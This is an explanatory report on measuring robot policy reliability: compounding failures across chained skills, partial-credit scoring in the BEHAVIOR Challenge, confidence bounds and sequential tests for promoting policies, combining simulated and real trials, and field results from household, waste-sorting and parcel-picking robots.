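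The experiments used 44 single-skill tasks from LIBERO and a copy of each with one change to the scene, such as an open drawer or an object in a container. They tested OpenVLA, a vision-language-action (VLA) model, and three smaller imitation-learning networks.

| Policy | Tasks with lower success after the change | Average relative loss on those tasks | Success in changed scenes | The same after training on more data |
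|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-RESNET-RNN | 68% | 67% | 25% | 31% |
| BC-RESNET-T | 66% | 35% | 67% | 54% |
| BC-VIT-T | 50% | 34% | 74% | 64% |
| OpenVLA | 66% | 54% | 54% | 54% |

The losses in the third column cover only the tasks that got worse, so the average loss over all 44 tasks was smaller. Chance alone could make up to half of the tasks look worse, so the 50 per cent for BC-VIT-T is weak evidence of harm. With two or three changes per scene, however, losses became more frequent and larger on average.

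Yang and colleagues replayed the original demonstrations in 1,727 changed scenes and kept the replays that still succeeded. This gave them 57,000 demonstrations, nearly 30 times the original number, but only the weakest policy improved. They suggest that some of the models could not handle such varied images. None of the four policies had a wrist camera, and Fei and colleagues later found that several VLAs handled extra objects well. Current policies may therefore lose less performance than these four did.

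### The same skills from clean starts and in a chain

When a robot performs real skills in sequence, each skill inherits both the robot's position and the look of the scene from the one before. Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026) measured the combined effect in *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, using BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulator of household tasks. They trained versions of π0.5 for skills such as moving to an object, picking it up and opening a door. They first started each skill from a saved moment in a human demonstration, just before the person performed that step. Then a software agent called the same skills one after another, each starting where the last had ended, while a vision-language model checked the results.

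The robot succeeded in 90 of 104 attempts (87 per cent) when it started from the saved moments, but completed only one of ten tasks when it had to chain the steps. Much of that difference is expected, because the chance of failure accumulates over the steps. The tasks have 4 to 26 steps, and if every step succeeded 87 per cent of the time and the first failure ended the rollout, the robot would complete about two of the ten tasks. With one rollout per task, there is too little data to distinguish that from the one success observed.

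The share of steps completed gives a clearer comparison. For a task of n steps with success rate p at each step, the expected share is

(p + p² + … + pⁿ)/n.

Averaged over the ten tasks, this comes to about 45 per cent. In 30 rollouts, the robot completed only 19.5 per cent of the steps on average, even though the agent could retry. Long tasks also need a lot of navigation, which succeeded in only 27 of 35 separate tests. But even if every step had an 80 per cent success rate, the robot would be expected to complete 33 per cent of the steps. The remaining gap suggests that the skills did worse when they started from the states that earlier skills left behind. Differences in scoring may also explain some of the gap, because one person judged progress from videos and gave no credit for valid plans that differed from the reference.

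Rui and colleagues sorted 130 failed attempts from one round by cause. In 58, the robot reached the object but could not grasp, operate or place it properly. In 37, the target was out of view or the robot chose the wrong one, and in 35, the robot stopped too far away for the next skill. The checking model at first accepted a move as soon as the robot reached the right area. When the researchers required the target to be within arm's reach, the robot repeated more of its moves and switched on a radio, a task it had failed before. *MobiAgent* (2026) also lists a mismatch between one skill's final pose and the next skill's start among its system's main failures.

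### Success by number of stages

CALVIN, a simulated benchmark from 2022, tests whether a policy can follow five single-action instructions in a row. *LADDER* (2026) instead puts up to ten object placements into one instruction. Its longer tasks mostly extend shorter ones in the same scene, the objects stay the same size, and the time limit grows with the number of placements.

The table compares two ways of instructing the same policies. Each product is the success rate for one placement raised to the power of two or five.

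| Instruction | 1 placement | 2 placements | Product for 2 | 5 placements | Product for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All placements at once | 85.4% | 26.9% | 73% | 0.0% | 45% |
| One at a time, with checks and retries | 80.2% | 58.4% | 64% | 8.3% | 33% |

The policies had learned mainly from demonstrations of single placements, so a long instruction was unfamiliar from the start, which explains much of the first row. Splitting the instruction brought the result for two placements close to the product, but the result for five was still far below it. The products are only a rough standard, because some longer tasks have extra requirements, such as moving one object twice or leaving another alone.

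Better supervision would not have closed the gap, because even a version that read from the simulator exactly when each placement was complete finished only 11.1 per cent of the five-placement tasks. More time would not have helped much either, since half of the failed rollouts completed nothing new after the first 28 per cent of their time.

Real robots showed the same pattern. A WidowX arm succeeded in 66.7 per cent of single placements but only 1.2 per cent of tasks that required several. Across the two types of arm tested, splitting the instructions raised success on the longer tasks to between 31 and 58 per cent.

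The best system in *LADDER*, which scored 62 per cent over all simulated tasks, had the language model GPT-6 Astra choose each movement command instead of using a learned skill. The simulator gave the model exact depth measurements and paused while it computed, neither of which would happen at the bin.

### When multiplied success rates mislead

The chance of completing a task equals the product of its stages' success rates if each rate is measured from the states that the earlier stages produced. Rates measured from clean starts seem to have made this estimate too high in Rui and colleagues' tests, and rates taken from other tasks can make it too high or too low. For example, in *Behavior-Skill* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2026), π0.5 opened the door in 9 per cent of attempts when making popcorn and 78 per cent when cooking hot dogs.

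The product is also too high when the robot loses track of its progress. In one *LADDER* task, the robot must put a spoon on a cloth, then in a pot, then back on the cloth. The spoon is on the cloth after both the first and third steps, so the robot cannot tell from the latest image whether it has finished. Systems built on learned policies completed an average of 2.3 per cent of such tasks, although most of these tasks were also among the longest.

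In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report that a VLA succeeded in 80 per cent of single tasks, but a system built on it completed only 19 of 100 rollouts with 2 to 15 stages. Compounding errors alone could produce a gap of that size. If each stage succeeded independently 80 per cent of the time, the system would complete about 21 per cent of seven-stage tasks and 17 per cent of eight-stage tasks. But Wang and colleagues traced only 53 per cent of the failures to manipulation. They traced another 26 per cent to navigation and the position of the robot's base, and 21 per cent to planning, where the system often lost track of what it had done. Adding guidance from demonstration videos, a memory of earlier images, and small corrections to the positions of the base and gripper raised completion to 47 per cent without retraining the VLA.

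If a robot can retry, multiplying single-stage success rates that count only first attempts underestimates its overall success. Rui and colleagues' robot failed twice during the rollout in which it switched on the radio, and a simple product would have treated that rollout as a failure. In *LADDER*, however, adding a visual check and retries to an otherwise similar system raised overall success only from 21.7 to 25.0 per cent.

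Multiplying the success rates of individual placements can also underestimate how often a robot completes the whole task, because successes cluster. In one part of *LADDER*, π0.5 received whole instructions and completed 66.7 per cent of the placements in four-placement tasks. The fourth power of that rate is 20 per cent, fairly close to the 14.6 per cent of rollouts that completed all four. In ten-placement tasks, it completed 60.3 per cent of the placements, which predicts full completion in 0.6 per cent of rollouts, but 2 of 32 rollouts completed all ten. For six-placement tasks, the same calculation predicts fewer than one complete rollout out of 48, but there were 5. The placement rates already include second attempts, so retries cannot explain the excess. Some tasks or layouts were probably much easier than others.

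### Partial credit in the BEHAVIOR challenge

The BEHAVIOR Challenge, an annual competition in BEHAVIOR-1K, is the largest public comparison on long household tasks. The 2026 edition had 100 tasks, twice as many as in 2025, and people took about six minutes on average to demonstrate one (BEHAVIOR Challenge, 2026). The organisers rank entries by Q-score, which BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* (2025) defines as the fraction of a task's goal conditions that the robot satisfies, so an unfinished task can still earn credit.

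The Q-score is the share of rollouts that succeed completely plus the credit from unfinished ones. The last column below is that credit divided by the share of unfinished rollouts. The 2026 results come from *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which describes the second-placed system.

| Entry, on hidden test scenes | Q-score | Complete success | Average credit for an unfinished rollout |
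|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first place | 0.260 | 12.4% | 0.16 |
| 2026, first place | 0.683 | 48.2% | 0.39 |
| 2026, second place | 0.615 | 41.2% | 0.35 |
| 2026, sixth place | 0.484 | 28.9% | 0.27 |

On the 50 tasks from 2025, He and colleagues' system completed 38.1 per cent of public test rollouts, compared with 11.2 per cent for the 2025 winner, despite a shorter time limit, so the improvement is not due to easier tasks. But averages hide large differences between tasks. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), which describes the ninth-placed entry, reports a Q-score of at least 0.75 on 13 tasks and zero on eight.

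The leaderboards list scores without analysing failures, so explanations have to come from the teams. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), the 2025 winner's own account, attributes about half of the winner's score to partial successes. It argues that longer tasks are harder to complete simply because they have more steps, while partial success remains achievable. Suppose a robot must make ten independent placements and its success rate for each rises from 60 to 75 per cent. Partial credit rises by the same 15 points, but the chance of completing all ten rises only from 0.6 to 5.6 per cent.

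The two measures can rank entries differently. On the public scenes in 2025, the eventual winner had a Q-score of 0.26 and completed 11.2 per cent of rollouts. The team SimpleAI Robot had a lower Q-score, 0.19, but completed 14.0 per cent.

Partial credit can also understate what a policy can do. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, π0.5 scored zero on washing a baseball cap, yet it completed 80 per cent of the steps when each step started from a state restored from a demonstration. In the full rollouts, an early failure kept it from reaching the later steps. Developers need the step-level result to decide what to train next, but for the user the robot has still failed to wash the cap.

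Complete success usually matters more to a user than partial progress. A robot that puts a bag of popcorn in a microwave but leaves the door open saves the user little work. Partial credit is a fair measure when the completed work is useful by itself and someone can easily see what is missing, as with a tray that holds nine of ten parts.

A user also needs to know how often one fixed system succeeds on its first try. When He and colleagues took the best result for each starting arrangement from all their past evaluations, complete success rose to 79.5 per cent, nearly double the official figure. The BEHAVIOR Challenge rules forbid such selection, and a deployed robot cannot reset the kitchen and try again. Tests on hidden scenes are also needed. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports 45.4 per cent complete success for its system on the public scenes, while the entry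 with the same system name achieved 32.0 per cent on the hidden ones. The two configurations may have differed, but a developer who saw only the public result would have expected too much.

### Testing a chain of skills

For the box-packing task, the developers could have version 2 pack 40 boxes from start to finish, with nobody straightening a washer or resetting the arm between stages. Here are invented results, next to success rates from separate tests with tidy starting positions:

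| Stage | Boxes that reached it | Completed at the first try | Completed after a retry | Success from tidy starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay the washer | 40 | 36 | 2 | 95% |
| Stand the bolt | 38 | 20 | 4 | 90% |
| Close the lid | 24 | 22 | 1 | 95% |

The results from tidy starts predict that version 2 will complete 81 per cent of the boxes, but it completed 23 of 40 (58 per cent). Nearly all of the shortfall comes from the bolt stage, which succeeded in 24 of the 38 boxes that reached it (63 per cent).

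To find the reason, the developers can save the state of each box after the washer stage and start the bolt skill from those states, alternating with tidy starts. A simulator can restore the saved states exactly, and in a test cell an image overlay helps a person recreate them. If the bolt falls mainly when the washer lies in the middle, they can require the washer stage to leave it at the side, or record new demonstrations with the washer in the middle. They should then repeat the full runs with new starting arrangements and the normal time limit, and also count how often the robot undoes a completed stage, for example by knocking over the bolt as it closes the lid.

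## Statistics: how many real trials are needed and what simulation can add

Version 2 packed 23 of 40 boxes in the invented test above, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42 to 72 per cent. More trials would narrow that range. A skill that is nearly ready for use is harder to assess, because its failures may be so rare that none occur in a test.

### What a clean record proves

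Suppose version 2 fails in a share p of its picks, and one pick's result does not affect the next. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean record, the 95 per cent upper bound on p is the failure rate at which such a record would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a robot succeeds in all of 20 trials, the one-sided 95 per cent lower bound on its success rate is 0.05^(1/20), or 0.861, so its failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. A two-sided 95 per cent interval, which also allows for errors in the other direction, raises that limit to 17 per cent, matching the 83 per cent success rate that *Physical AI* quotes for the same record.

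Solving for n instead gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, the developers need about 2,995 trials without a failure (−2.996/−0.0010005). For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n is roughly 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
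| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

RoboDojo ran 180 real trials in about 3.4 hours. At that pace, 3,000 trials would take about 57 hours. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) similarly argues that fatal crashes are so rare that self-driving cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles without one to show with confidence that they match the human record.

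These numbers hold only if the trials are independent and randomly sample the conditions in which the robot will work. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, name two practices that invalidate such bounds: continuing until enough trials have succeeded, and letting conditions drift during the session, for example as the sun sets. They recommend writing down the number of trials and the rule for choosing starting conditions before the first rollout.

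Vincent and colleagues evaluate a policy in new surroundings by running trials there, because people often guess wrongly which changes will do harm. If version 2 succeeded in 38 of 50 picks at a new site, the developers could be 95 per cent confident that its success rate there was at least 64 per cent. For scores such as completion time, the method bounds the whole distribution, so it accounts for a small share of very slow picks even when the average is good.

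Bounding the failure rate separately for several conditions takes more trials, because each bound adds another chance of error. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests policies with 10,000 rollouts per type of disturbance, notes that certifying a whole operating range requires guarantees that hold for all its conditions at once. With ten lighting conditions, a simple way to keep the overall chance of error at 5 per cent is to allow 0.5 per cent for each. Ruling out a 5 per cent failure rate then takes 104 trials without a failure per condition instead of 59, or 1,040 in all.

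### Adding simulated runs to a few real ones

Simulated runs cost far less, but their success rate may be too high or too low. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, measure this error by running some trials twice, once on the real robot and once in a simulated copy with the same object in the same place. They then use the average difference to correct the result of many further simulated runs:

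estimate = (1/N) Σ Fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − Fᵢ).

The first sum covers the scores F of N unpaired simulated runs. The second covers n pairs of real and simulated runs, where Yᵢ is the real score and Fᵢ is the simulated score.

Suppose version 2 succeeds in 70 per cent of 1,000 simulated picks. In 50 pairs of real picks and simulated copies, it succeeds in 60 per cent of the real picks and 72 per cent of the copies. The simulated rate is 12 points too high in the pairs, so the estimated real success rate is 70 − 12 = 58 per cent.

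This estimate has no systematic error even if the simulator is poor, as long as the pairs and the other runs are random samples of the same conditions. But its precision depends on how well the simulator predicts individual picks. The variance is approximately Var(F)/N + Var(Y − F)/n, and the second term is usually larger because real trials are scarce. The table shows three possible sets of results for the 50 pairs. Each has 30 real and 36 simulated successes, so the estimate is 58 per cent in all three.

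| Both succeed | Only simulated succeeds | Only real succeeds | Both fail | Correlation | 95% margin of error | Real trials alone for the same margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 | 0 | 14 | 0.76 | ±9.4 points | 103 |
| 27 | 9 | 3 | 11 | 0.49 | ±13.5 points | 51 |
| 22 | 14 | 8 | 6 | 0.04 | ±18.3 points | 28 |

Fifty real picks alone would give a margin of error of ±13.6 points. Simulation roughly doubles their value in the first row, adds almost nothing in the second, and makes the estimate worse in the third. When real and simulated scores vary by similar amounts, simulation helps only if their correlation across trials of one policy exceeds about 0.5. A simulator that ranks different policies well, as in the earlier comparisons, may still be unable to predict which picks will fail.

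Badithela and colleagues tested the method, SureSim, on a real arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They used 60 pairs and gave partial credit for incomplete attempts. One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested it with other objects. Its real and simulated scores correlated at about 0.7. Adding 700 simulated runs reduced the width of the interval from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, which saved over 25 per cent of the real trials. For a version of π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was over 20 per cent. To raise these correlations, they averaged simulated runs from many slightly different starting positions for each real trial.

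The saving disappeared when they limited π0 to three easier starting positions. Its real scores averaged 0.98, and their correlation with the simulated scores was −0.05. The variance of the difference between real and simulated scores was 0.029, about twice the variance of the real scores, so no number of simulated runs could narrow the interval. This is a serious limitation for a promotion gate because a skill ready for release should also succeed nearly every time. If version 2 fails once in 1,000 picks, 60 pairs will probably contain no real failure, so the developers cannot check whether the simulator predicts failures correctly.

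Matched pairs can also be difficult or impossible to set up. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, propose a method that does not need them. It tests each possible success rate m by betting against it:

1. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1.
2. Before each real trial, the software uses the predictions of several simulators to choose a stake λ, which is positive for a bet that the true rate is above m and negative for a bet that it is below.
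3. The real result y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(y − m). Simulators whose predictions fit the results gain influence over later stakes.
4. If the wealth reaches 20, the software rules out m. The remaining values form the confidence interval.

If m is the true rate, the wealth does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This bound holds no matter how bad the simulators are or when the developers stop. Bad simulators only lead to poor bets and a wider interval.

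In tests that included a humanoid robot and recorded peg-in-hole trials, the intervals were on average 52 per cent narrower than those from nine other methods. The reduction was 32 per cent with up to 30 trials and only 10 per cent with up to ten. These figures are averages across the nine methods, so the gain over the best of them is smaller.

### How repeated looks lead to false promotions

Developers usually test more than once. They may check the results after 20 picks, run 20 more if the answer is unclear, and train another version if it is disappointing. An ordinary significance test keeps its 5 per cent error rate only if they make one comparison and check the results once. If they test five new versions that are all exactly as good as version 1, using separate data for each comparison, the chance that at least one seems significantly better is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 per cent.

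*You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (Yu, 2026) measures this problem for an AI agent that trains, tests and promotes robot policies without a person. All the paper's robot trials took place in simulation. Yu calculated how often the agent would wrongly promote a policy when comparing two that both succeed 56.5 per cent of the time. The agent would compare them after every 100 rollouts, up to 1,200, using McNemar's test, which counts the paired rollouts in which only one policy succeeded. If it stopped at the first significant result, it would make a false promotion in 16.1 per cent of cases, about three times the intended 5 per cent.

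Picking the highest score causes a similar error. Over five days, the agent tried to improve SmolVLA on LIBERO tasks. One early version succeeded in 63 per cent of 100 rollouts and was recorded as the best, and no later version beat that score. When Yu tested that version over 1,200 rollouts, it succeeded in 56.5 per cent. The highest of 27 scores, the number in this run, is on average 9.8 points too high.

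The agent had promoted the champion for a gain of 8 points. Yu then raised the requirement for immediate promotion to 12 points and required another paired test for smaller gains. The table shows how a 12-point margin would perform, along with two sequential tests, which allow researchers to check the results repeatedly as trials accumulate.

| Rule | False promotions when both policies are equal | Chance of detecting a true 8-point gain | Average rollouts when the true gain is 8 points |
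|---|---|---|---|
| McNemar's test after every 100 rollouts | 16.1% | not given | not given |
| 12-point margin, one comparison | 4.9% | 31% | 100 |
| Sequential betting test | 0.3% | 61% | 920 |
| Sequential likelihood-ratio test | 0.7% | 86% | 700 |

The 12-point margin would miss more than two-thirds of real 8-point improvements. The sequential tests detect more of them but need seven to nine times as many rollouts.

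In another experiment, Yu compared ways of choosing between eight saved versions from one training run. Taking the last version required no testing and gave 60 per cent success on held-out tasks. The 8-point rule gave 51.8 per cent and the 12-point rule 50 per cent, although the stricter rule reduced false promotions from 0.005 to 0.001 per run. The comparison favoured taking the last version because it happened to be the best of the eight. In a run that got worse towards the end, the rules could do better than taking the last version.

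Sequential tests also depend on testing both policies under comparable conditions. When Yu simulated conditions that affected only one policy, false promotions rose to between 12 and 50 per cent. At the bin, this could happen if the developers tested version 1 on Monday and version 2 on Tuesday under different light. Alternating the versions on the same layouts, as Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend, reduces the risk.

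### Sequential tests for real robots

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, apply the betting idea to comparing two policies. Their test, N-SCORE, starts with an evidence value of 1 and updates it after each pair of trials:

new evidence = old evidence × [1 + ξ × (version 2's score − version 1's score)].

The software sets ξ to a value between 0 and 1 before it receives the new scores. If version 2 is no better than version 1, the evidence does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent. With ξ fixed at 0.5 and pass/fail scores, a pair in which only version 2 succeeds multiplies the evidence by 1.5. A pair in which only version 1 succeeds halves it, and a tie leaves it unchanged. Eight wins and no losses for version 2 would raise the evidence to 25.6, enough to promote version 2.

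Giving partial credit for progress on a task can reduce the number of trials needed. Snyder and colleagues reanalysed 500 real trials of two policies on five long tasks. The sequential tests needed between 376 and 426 trials with pass/fail scores, but between 260 and 286 with partial credit. On the apple-cutting and litter-cleaning tasks, 50 trials per policy were too few to show which policy was better on success alone, but 23 to 36 were enough with partial credit. However, partial credit compares average progress, which can rank policies differently from complete success.

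For pass/fail scores, an earlier test called STEP usually stops sooner. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) sets a maximum number of trials and spreads the permitted error evenly over them. In simulations and real trials, STEP needed up to 32 per cent fewer trials than other sequential tests. For two towel-folding policies that succeeded in 56 and 92 per cent of 50 trials, STEP would have stopped after 19 trials each.

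Comparing policies with similar success rates still takes many real trials. In the same study, 100 real trials per policy were not enough to distinguish success rates of 59 and 68 per cent, or 68 and 76 per cent. If those were the true rates, the researchers would have needed to plan for about 500 trials per policy.

The number of pairs to compare rises quickly as policies are added, reaching 21 for seven policies. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) gives more trials to policies that are hard to separate. Once it has decided one pair, it transfers that pair's share of the permitted error to the remaining pairs. For four RoboArena policies, this took about half as many real trials as dividing the permitted error equally.

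AnyRank can use simulated results to plan the real trials, and its error guarantee holds even if the predictions are wrong. But the benefit may be small. For towel folding, a video model whose predictions correlated well with real results (r = 0.89) reduced the number of trials only from 204 to 195. AnyRank also left the top five of seven RoboArena policies tied after 5,106 evaluations, although the leaderboard's own method puts them in a definite order. Researchers use this ranking to check simulators, so part of what they check against is still uncertain.

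A skill in use will probably go through many updates, and each test adds another chance of a false promotion. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) gives each update its own permitted error rate. The candidate must stay fixed during its test and never train on the test data. At the bin, the developers could allow 2.5 per cent for the first update, 1.25 per cent for the second, and keep halving the rate for each later one. The total chance of a false promotion would then stay below 5 per cent, however many updates they made.

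### Conditions that nobody sampled

More trials cannot reveal how version 2 performs in conditions that the test never includes. Suppose such conditions make up a share q of the picks at work, and the test gives an upper bound b on the failure rate in all other conditions. The overall failure rate could then be as high as

(1 − q)b + q.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, b, the upper limit on the failure rate, is 0.1 per cent. If 2 per cent of the parts at work arrive in plastic bags, the test had none, and the robot fails on all of them, the overall failure rate could be as high as 0.98 × 0.1 + 2, or about 2.1 per cent. Ten times as many trials without bags would lower this limit only to about 2.0 per cent. Reweighting, as in the earlier calculation for odd parts, cannot help because the test has no results for bagged parts to reweight.

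*BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) presents a method for deciding when a VLA should refrain from acting, with the aim of keeping safety violations below 5 per cent. The median violation rate was 2.7 per cent in conditions like those used to set the method's thresholds, and it stayed below 5 per cent with a different selection of objects. The rate rose to 8.7 per cent when a noise setting went beyond the range used to set the thresholds, and to 11.2 per cent with still more noise. The paper recommends setting the thresholds with a slightly wider range of noise than developers expect in use.

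A promotion gate can also miss a hazard that doesn't appear in the robot's own readings. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, Yang and Xu (2026) had a language-model agent control a simulated arm and improve its own instructions. A new version replaced the old one only if it completed at least three more validation rollouts and was no less safe. On held-out tasks, the gripper still touched the table seven times, each time under an improved version. The part of the finger that made contact was always 12 millimetres below the tip position that the agent's tools reported. Yang and Xu conclude that the motion controller should enforce the necessary clearance, which would protect the table in untested situations too.

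The developers can estimate q before release by examining live images and sensor readings from shadow operation. They could randomly sample 3,000 picks and count those with a part type, light level or delay outside the tested range. If they found none, the rule of three would put q below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The count would miss any condition that neither the sensors nor a person reviewing the log could detect, such as an invisible film of oil.

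## Observations of robots at work

An invisible film of oil would matter on the first shift in which version 2 gripped the bolts. Robots at work encounter such conditions whether or not anyone thought to test for them. But developers have less control over what a robot encounters at work than in tests, and companies seldom publish field results alongside an earlier test of the same skill. Most field figures therefore show how well a robot performed, but not how far its performance fell after testing.

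### Thirty rented homes

In September 2026 Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, tested its model Helix 2.5 in 30 homes that the robots had never entered. As Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports, the robots completed 56 per cent of whole tasks, against 9 per cent for a model trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour. Park (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, gives the counts from Figure's chart and the rules for success:

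| Task | What counted as success | Time limit | Without human data | With human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 1 minute per toy | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 3 minutes per towel | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Making a bed | Pillows and duvet corners at the head of the bed, duvet spread out | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
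| All three | | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

The chart's total for the weaker model is 8.3 per cent, although Figure reports 9 per cent in the text. Both models had the same design and learned the three tasks from the same robot data, collected elsewhere by Figure. Only the stronger model had first trained on recordings of people. Figure used one fixed version per task in all the homes and did not use the test results to choose it. If a person had to step in for safety, the trial ended and counted as a failure, so human help could not raise the score.

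The scoring is strict, because a 40 per cent chance of putting away all 14 toys would correspond to about 94 per cent per toy if each toy were an independent attempt. *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园), quotes Tony Zhao of the rival company Sunday Robotics, who argued that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation. Sunday's robot folded 778 of 785 garments (99.1 per cent) in trials of one garment each. At that rate it would complete about 96 per cent of four-garment trials, far above Figure's 62 per cent for towels, though the fabrics and surroundings differed.

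Figure also reported at least one success in every home, but this is weak evidence of reliability. With an average of 14 trials per home, a policy that succeeded in only 30 per cent of independent trials would have about an 82 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in each of 30 homes. Success rates for each home would be more informative, because trials in the same home share its furniture and light. If all 420 trials were independent, the margin of error on the 56 per cent would be about 5 points. With a correlation of 0.1 between trials in the same home, it would be about 7 points.

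These were tests rather than ordinary household use. Figure rented the homes, supplied the toys, towels and bedding, and had people scatter them. The 极客公园 writer thought the homes in the video still looked like 30 well-lit show flats.

The published accounts give no laboratory success rate for the three tasks. The closest thing to one is a comparison reported in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, by Tencent's technology news service, 腾讯科技. Figure compared Helix 2.5 with a policy based on its previous model, Helix 02, which had learned from data from Figure's own test site. Helix 2.5 reached a "comparable" success rate with half as much task data, but the article gives neither rate. Even with both rates, the comparison could not separate the effect of the model from that of the surroundings, because both differed.

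Figure also found that the open-loop error in predicting recorded actions fell steadily as it increased the human data up to eightfold. But it published home success rates only with and without human data, so the error curve does not show how much another doubling would raise success in a home.

### A waste-sorting fleet and its test rooms

Google's former robotics projects provide a more useful before-and-after comparison. *Deep RL at Scale* (Herzog, Rao et al., 2023) describes mobile robots trained with reinforcement learning to move misplaced waste between recycling, compost and landfill bins. Twenty robots practised at 20 waste stations in "robot classrooms". Over two years, successive versions of the system also ran on 23 robots serving 30 stations in three working office buildings.

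The researchers first separated the effect of a new location from the effect of new waste. They set up a scene like those in the classrooms at one station in each building. The success rate was 92.7 per cent in the classrooms and 93 per cent in the offices, so the new rooms alone made no measurable difference.

Waste left by office workers was harder. It included overflowing bins, tightly packed trays, spilled liquids and packaging too large for the gripper. Herzog and colleagues weighed the misplaced waste before and after each visit:

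| Period | Station visits | Reduction in misplaced waste, by weight |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 to February 2022 | 51 | 52% |
| November 2021 to April 2022 | 15 | 53% |
| May to August 2022 | 277 | 39% |

The 93 and 39 per cent figures do not show a fall in success, because one is a share of objects and the other a share of weight. Suppose a station holds nine misplaced wrappers of 5 grams each and one misplaced 400-gram bottle. A robot that moves only the wrappers has sorted 90 per cent of the objects but 10 per cent of the weight. The figures also cover 343 of the project's 3,803 visits.

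The drop to 39 per cent was measured the same way throughout, so it is better evidence of a change in conditions. Few people were in the offices during the first two periods because of the pandemic. When more people returned, the waste became more varied. The software had also changed, and the early figures come from very few visits, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Herzog and colleagues used the field results to improve their tests. The same pile of rubbish seldom appeared twice, so they rebuilt common and difficult scenes in the classrooms, where every version of the system could attempt them repeatedly. On nine difficult scenes based on the offices, the final system sorted 84 per cent of the misplaced objects. These scenes are a more useful release test than the easier scene, on which it scored 93 per cent, but they still omit any situation the team did not think to rebuild.

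### Parcels by the million

Amazon's Robin robots, which pick parcels from a pile on a conveyor and place them on small mobile robots, use learning for a narrower part of the job. The software generates many possible picks, a learned model predicts each one's chance of success, and conventional software checks the best candidates for collisions. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) reports that the system handled up to 5 million parcels a day and more than 200 million during the evaluation. A later paper, *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023), puts the fleet's total above 2 billion.

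At 5 million picks a day, a fault that occurs once in a million picks appears about five times daily. A test of 3,000 picks would have a 0.3 per cent chance of revealing it. Neither the fleet total nor the training data gives Robin's success rate. About 15 per cent of the 395,000 picks used for training were failures, but the developers deliberately included a larger share of failures than the robots produced, so this figure greatly overstates Robin's failure rate in ordinary work.

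The Amazon team distinguished three kinds of failure. In a planning failure, the software finds no pick that the arm can safely attempt. In a holding failure, the arm drops the parcel or cannot hold it. In a multi-pick failure, the arm lifts more than one parcel at once. A success rate based only on attempted picks would leave out every planning failure.

The older rules nearly always chose a point close to the middle of a parcel, so ordinary logs contained little information about other points. Shadow logs have the same problem. For one training set, the developers replaced about 41,000 of the rules' picks with picks at random points. This caused some dropped parcels but provided the kind of overlap that off-policy evaluation needs.

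In a comparison in the production system, the learned ranking performed better than hand-written rules. The comparison does not show how much a laboratory score would have overestimated either method's performance in production.

### Long runs and factory shifts

Long continuous runs can reveal overheating, memory leaks and loose cables, and they test whether a robot can recover without a reset. Physical Intelligence, a company that develops robot policies, reported in November 2025 that one of its models had made espresso drinks for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. 腾讯科技 reported that Helix 02, trained on data collected in the place where it would work, sorted packages for 200 hours.

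Reports of running time should include the number of stoppages. If stoppages occur at a constant average rate, the rule of three applies to hours as well as picks, so a run of T hours without a stoppage gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 3/T stoppages an hour. A 13-hour run without a stoppage is consistent with an average of one every 4.3 hours, and a 200-hour run with one every 67 hours. Neither bound holds if the company made ten attempts and published the longest. A count of stoppages also misses some failures, because a robot can keep running while it drops every fifth package.

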